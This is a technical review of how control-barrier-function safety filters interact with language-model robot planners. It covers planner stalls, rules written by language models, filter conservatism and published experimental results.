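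A language-model planner runs much more slowly than the safety filter below it. In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (2025), GPT-4o steered a small wheeled robot above a safety filter and could update its commands at most 1.5 times a second. The CBF filter in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) runs on a robot arm 45 times a second. At those rates, the filter would process at least 30 commands between planner updates, so the planner could not follow the filter's corrections as they happen. The planner works from a description of the scene, which usually leaves out the filter.

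### Steps that the filter blocks

Suppose table A is 50 cm deep and the base extends 30 cm in front of its own centre. The base would then be 5 cm from the table at SAFER's goal. If SAFER's filter has the wall robot's settings (a margin of 0.2 m/s and a decay rate of 1 per second), the base stops 20 cm from the table when there is no disturbance, 15 cm short of the goal. The motion controller keeps commanding forward speed and the filter keeps removing it, so the step never ends.

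The planner's description of the scene has not changed, so "Move Robot 1 to table A" still looks like the right next step. If the language model learns from a timeout that the step failed, it can only guess why. Stopping 20 cm from the table would help if the arm can reach its object from there, but approaching from another side would not, because the margin applies on that side too.

The best measurement of such stalls comes from a planner that is not a language model. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) simulates a ball that must reach a goal in a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block. The planner uses a world model, a network that compresses camera images and the ball's motion into a list of numbers and predicts how pushes change them. Two scenes that differed only in the block's position gave almost identical numbers,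 so the planner could not take the block into account. When the filter refuses a push, the ball brakes and the planner searches again without information about why the push failed.

The filters in the table receive different inputs. Mootz and colleagues calibrated each filter to accept about 2 percent of unsafe actions. They measured refusals on recorded random actions and the values in the other columns on 109 episodes with a reachable goal.

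| Filter's input | Safe actions refused | Goal reached | Stopped short | Ended in contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 72% | 0% | 28% |
| True state, including the block | 26% | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| Separate encoder trained on safety labels | 19% | 72% | 22% | 6% |
| Planner's own numbers | 30% | 39% | 61% | 0% |
| Planner's numbers, retrained with safety labels | 32% | 32% | 68% | 0% |

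The two better filters mostly turned contacts into stops and barely changed the share of goals reached. The other two also stopped the ball in many episodes that would have succeeded. The rejection rate alone does not predict how often a planner stalls. A filter given the true state rejected nearly as many recorded actions as the filter that used the planner's own numbers, but stopped the ball about a third as often.

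Mootz and colleagues also measure how many safe actions a filter must refuse because of its input. They divide the input and the action into cells and compute the share of safe actions that fall in the same cell as an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share to accept no unsafe action in the data. The share was 44 to 46 percent for the separate encoder and 94 to 97 percent for the other two learned inputs. The filters in the table can make different decisions within a cell, so they refuse less.

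### What the filter could report

The filter's quadratic program already produces most of the information the planner lacks. The filtered command satisfies the active constraint with no slack, and solvers return a multiplier that identifies that constraint. The value of $h$ gives the remaining safety margin, and the solver also reports infeasibility.

Running the program again without the robust margin would show whether uncertainty is responsible. The second run would still let SAFER's base approach, so the report could name table A's constraint and attribute the missing 15 cm to the margin. The planner could then choose another place to work or request a better measurement instead of repeating the step.

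Published systems send other information back to the language model. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) includes two of them. Inner Monologue sends task-success signals, scene descriptions and human comments. LLM³ sends the failures of a motion planner, a program that searches for a collision-free path. If the motion planner uses the table's true outline without the filter's margin, it finds a path to SAFER's goal and reports no failure.

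*Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems* (2026) comes closer to giving the planner a full report. Before execution, a checker compares a factory plan with safety rules, such as a requirement that one machine move before another. If the plan breaks a rule, the language model receives the rule, a trace showing how the violation happens and instructions for repair, and has a fixed number of attempts to correct the plan. The checker can test these rules without moving anything because they concern the order of steps, whereas a robust margin depends on distances and speeds that arise during the motion.

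*Foundation Models to the Rescue* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model only after the robots have stalled. The robots must stay within communication range of one another, so one stuck robot holds up the whole group. A learned CBF controller prevents collisions. When the group's average speed is below 0.2 and its average distance from the goals is above 0.4, a program sends the model the robots' positions and goals, the safety and communication radii, and the obstacles seen so far. The model picks a leader and a few waypoints, and the others follow the leader for 100 control steps.

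Garg and colleagues designed or chose test environments where the controller deadlocks, so no robot reached its goal without a planner. In the complex environments, more robots reached their goals with language or vision-language models as planners than with a standard grid search. Every waypoint passes through the low-level controller, so the language model cannot cause a collision as long as that controller's safety guarantee holds.

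*The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) proves that groups of robots under CBF filters deadlock on the boundary of the safe set, like the single robot stuck on top of its round obstacle. A new waypoint can free them by changing the nominal command. It would not open a passage that a margin has closed, as in the blocked gap of the first section, but both situations trigger the same speed test. The prompt contains the safety radius but no margin or decay rate, so the model could choose a waypoint on the far side of a closed passage and cause the same stall.

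### SAFER's safety planner and its barrier layer

SAFER addresses safety in both the text of the plan and the motor commands. One language model writes a task plan, and a second receives it with a list of safety rules and returns feedback, such as pointing out a missing check before two robots use the same table. The first model then revises the plan. Khan and colleagues use two models because a single model would have to fit both the history of a long task and all the safety rules into its limited input.

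The safety planner also writes constraints for the robots, and a parser turns them into barrier functions. "Robot 1 must not collide with table A" becomes a fixed polygon around the table. "Stay away from users" becomes a region that moves with each person and whose size depends on that person's access level. Some constraints apply throughout the task and others only during one step. The arms are controlled through forces and torques, so the filter limits the second derivative of $h$:

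$$\ddot h(x,u) + k_1 h(x) + k_2 \dot h(x) \;\ge\; 0$$

The gains $k_1$ and $k_2$ together act as the decay rate. The condition has no robust margin for errors in the arm's model, so any extra caution would have to come from the gains and the size of the regions the parser creates.

When an action fails, for example because a gripper is misaligned, a feedback module reports the failure and a suggested correction to the task planner. Khan and colleagues do not describe any signal from the barrier layer to this module.

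The tests of SAFER's planning half used 40 tasks from COHERENT, a benchmark for teams of different robots. Another language model counted each plan's violations of 15 risk criteria. Compared with GPT-4o without SAFER, average violations fell by 47 percent when SAFER used GPT-4o and by 77.5 percent when it used DeepSeek-r1, a model trained for longer reasoning. The second figure combines the effects of adding SAFER and changing the model, and the published figures include no DeepSeek-r1 run without SAFER. With SAFER in both cases, replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-r1 lowered the average from 18.3 violations per task to 7.8 and lengthened the plans from 15.0 to 19.3 steps.

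These results score the text of plans, so the barrier layer did not affect them. It ran in a hardware demonstration in which two arms, one on a mobile base, had to put a spray can in a box. When a person approached, one arm moved back. It picked up the can afterwards, and the robots finished the task. Khan and colleagues did not repeat the task without the barrier layer or with different margins, so the demonstration does not isolate the filter's effect on task completion. If the person had stayed beside the table, the plan would still have listed "pick the can" as the next step while the filter kept the arm away.

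### Rules that a language model writes

Brunke and colleagues use a language model, GPT-4o, to find dangers that a collision check cannot detect. The robot builds a 3D map from camera images and labels the objects in it. The model receives the names of the object in the gripper and an object in the scene, and returns any spatial relation between them that it classifies as unsafe. For a cup of water and a laptop, it returns "above". The filter extends the laptop's outline upwards past the limit of the robot's workspace and fits a smooth shape around it, and the gripper has to stay outside that shape.

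Every such rule removes states from the safe set. A 35 by 25 cm laptop on a 120 by 60 cm table takes away 12 percent of the area over the table, at every height, so the arm has to carry the cup around the laptop. It may cross freely when it holds a dry sponge. If the language model wrongly applies the rule to a harmless object, the arm loses that space with no gain in safety, and an oracle filter with the same list of rules would lose it too.

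Brunke and colleagues compared the model's rules with a set of more than 50 correct ones. When one prompt asked for all the rules at once, 29 percent of the model's rules were correct, and they included 78 percent of the correct set. With a separate prompt for each pair of objects and relation, these figures rose to 60 and 99 percent. For every 50 correct rules, the single prompt would miss 11 and add about 95 false ones, while the separate prompts would miss at most one and add about 33. They adjusted the final prompt until it was accurate enough on a validation set, so the error rate on new scenes could be higher. On the robot, they repeated each question and took the majority answer, but they do not report how many false rules remained.

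A person then steered the arm along 40 trajectories per filter, across five cases in which the gripper held an object or was empty. Without a filter, the arm broke a rule 11 to 70 percent of the time, depending on the case. With a filter that only prevented collisions, the range was 0 to 65 percent, and with the semantic filter it was zero in every case. These percentages count violations of the semantic filter's own rules, so they show that it enforced those rules but not that the rules were right. A false rule would even make the semantic filter look better, because the unfiltered arm would sometimes break it.

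The clearest evidence on task performance comes from a bottle-transport test, in which people completed 132 transports per hour with the filter and 120 without it. However, a human operator can see the arm stop and steer around the forbidden region, which a planner with only a text description cannot do. Brunke and colleagues also ran the filter above learned policies in a real kitchen, but for those runs they report barrier values instead of completed tasks.

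Two other systems update the rules while the robot works. In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (2024), a robot infers new constraints from images and a person's comments. *From Words to Safety* (2025) translates instructions for a moving robot into templates that a safety filter can enforce. A person's feedback could also lead the robot to drop a false rule, but only if the person notices that the rule is causing the detour.

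### When the model sets the decay rate

The same language model also affects how fast the arm may approach a boundary. If it labels an object "caution", the filter that Brunke and colleagues designed lowers the maximum rate at which $h$ can fall, for example from $h^2$ to $\tfrac14 h^2$ per second. An arm that always moves as fast as the filter permits then takes 36 seconds instead of 9 to bring $h$ from 1 to 0.1. For the published comparison, they set the label by hand so that only the caution level differed between runs.

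A wrong caution label wastes time but leaves the safety guarantee intact. Both $h^2$ and $\tfrac14 h^2$ are zero at the boundary, so the arm stays in the safe set under either, as long as an allowed command exists. There may be no allowed command when the filter also has a robust margin. For example, if a caution label cuts the wall robot's decay rate from 1 to 0.25 per second, the narrowest gap the robot can pass widens from 0.4 to 1.6 m. A sudden change is also a problem for robots that cannot stop at once. The same cut would require a robot approaching at 1 m/s from 1 m away to slow to 0.25 m/s immediately.

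None of these systems lets a language model choose the robust margin. If a model chose too small a margin, the machine could leave the safe set, like the wall robot whose designer underestimated the disturbance. If the model writes the safe set, the filter's guarantee covers only the rules the model wrote. For example, the filter can guarantee that a cup stays away from a book but still let the cup pass over a laptop that the model left out.

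Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, propose a general argument for such arrangements. The language model sets parameters $\theta$ slowly, and a fast controller holds them constant between calls. They write the model's output as the ideal value plus an error $\delta$. If the controller's command varies with $\theta$ at a rate of at most $L$, the error changes the command by at most

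$$\|\Delta u\| \;\le\; L\,\|\delta\|$$

The fast loop can then treat the error as a disturbance, and input-to-state theory bounds its effect. Du and Chan call this a design template, not a theorem, because each system needs its own bound on $\delta$. The template fits a numerical setting such as a controller gain but fits a missing rule poorly, because nobody can say how large the error is when the model leaves a laptop off the list.

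In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025), a language model wrote several barrier functions for the same lane-keeping requirement, and the simulated car followed the same path with each. The paper's explanation is that its method uses the probability of staying safe rather than the value of the barrier. The safety requirement was fixed, so the simulation did not test what happens when the language model misunderstands it.

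### A filter that takes the rule as text

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) removes the parser. It trains one network to estimate how safe an action is, given the camera images and a sentence such as "avoid the milk box". The network estimates the same kind of reachability value as the quadruped's filter. If the value of the proposed action is too low, the filter samples other actions and takes the closest one that passes. The method has no formal guarantee.

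The table gives results over 50 simulated scenes per task. Each nominal controller follows a fixed plan that ignores the sentence. In the grabbing and wiping tasks, the sentence names objects that the arm must not hit. In the stacking tasks, it names the next block to pick up, but the nominal controller always reaches for the nearest one.

| Task | Measure | No filter | Filter with true state | Filter with cameras |
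|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grab a block | Task success | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| | Collisions | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Wipe a table | Dirt removed | 62% | 9% | 6% |
| | Collisions | 84% | 48% | 72% |
| Stack three blocks | Correct order | 0% | 82% | 80% |
| | Stack finished | 0% | 48% | 52% |
| Stack four blocks | Correct order | 0% | 94% | 64% |
| | Stack finished | 0% | 14% | 0% |

On the wiping task, the filter lost 53 of the 62 points even when it received every object's exact position, so better perception would recover little. Tabbara and colleagues found that the arm tends to jitter in front of an obstacle because the nominal controller keeps returning to its fixed plan. When two obstacles are close together, the filter may steer the arm away from one and into the other.

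A low success rate could also mean that the filter avoids every object, whatever the sentence says. The test for this used scenes with two objects, only one of which was named in the sentence. The nominal controller drove the arm towards the named object in one run and towards the harmless one in another. In the grabbing scenes, the arm touched the harmless object in 74 percent of runs and the named one in 26 percent. In the wiping scenes, the figures were 56 and 38 percent. The filter responds to the sentence, but it also prevented harmless contact in about a quarter of the grabbing runs and nearly half of the wiping runs. With objects that the filter had not seen in training, the grabbing figures were 60 and 52 percent, so the sentence made little difference.

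In the stacking tasks, the arm usually followed the instructed order, which only requires picking up the right block, but failed to complete the stack. The filter often left the gripper above the right block in a pose from which the fixed controller could not grasp it. With four blocks, the arm also knocked into blocks it had already stacked, because no rule forbade that. The filter that used the true state overrode 33 percent of the nominal commands, and the one that used cameras overrode 69 percent. A controller that received the order directly would have needed far fewer corrections.

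Tabbara and colleagues report that safety instructions had little effect on the actions of a vision-language-action model. They also tested whether vision-language models could replace the distance formula that labels the filter's training data. On 250 images with a violation and 250 without, the best model detected 56 percent of the violations and correctly labeled 95 percent of the harmless images as safe. Another model detected 86 percent of the violations but labeled only 36 percent of the harmless images as safe, so a filter trained on its labels would treat most harmless states as dangerous.

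### Isolating the filter's cost to a planner

Nobody has yet measured how often a CBF margin makes a language-model planner stall, or how much reporting the active constraint to the planner would help. The case for such reports rests on the filter's mathematics and on related systems that report other kinds of failure. A direct test would run one planner on the same tasks with and without the margin and with and without reports, in all four combinations, and count completed tasks, repeated steps and calls to the language model. With success rates near 70 percent, reliably detecting a 10-point gain would take about 290 runs per combination, which is practical in simulation but slow on a real robot.
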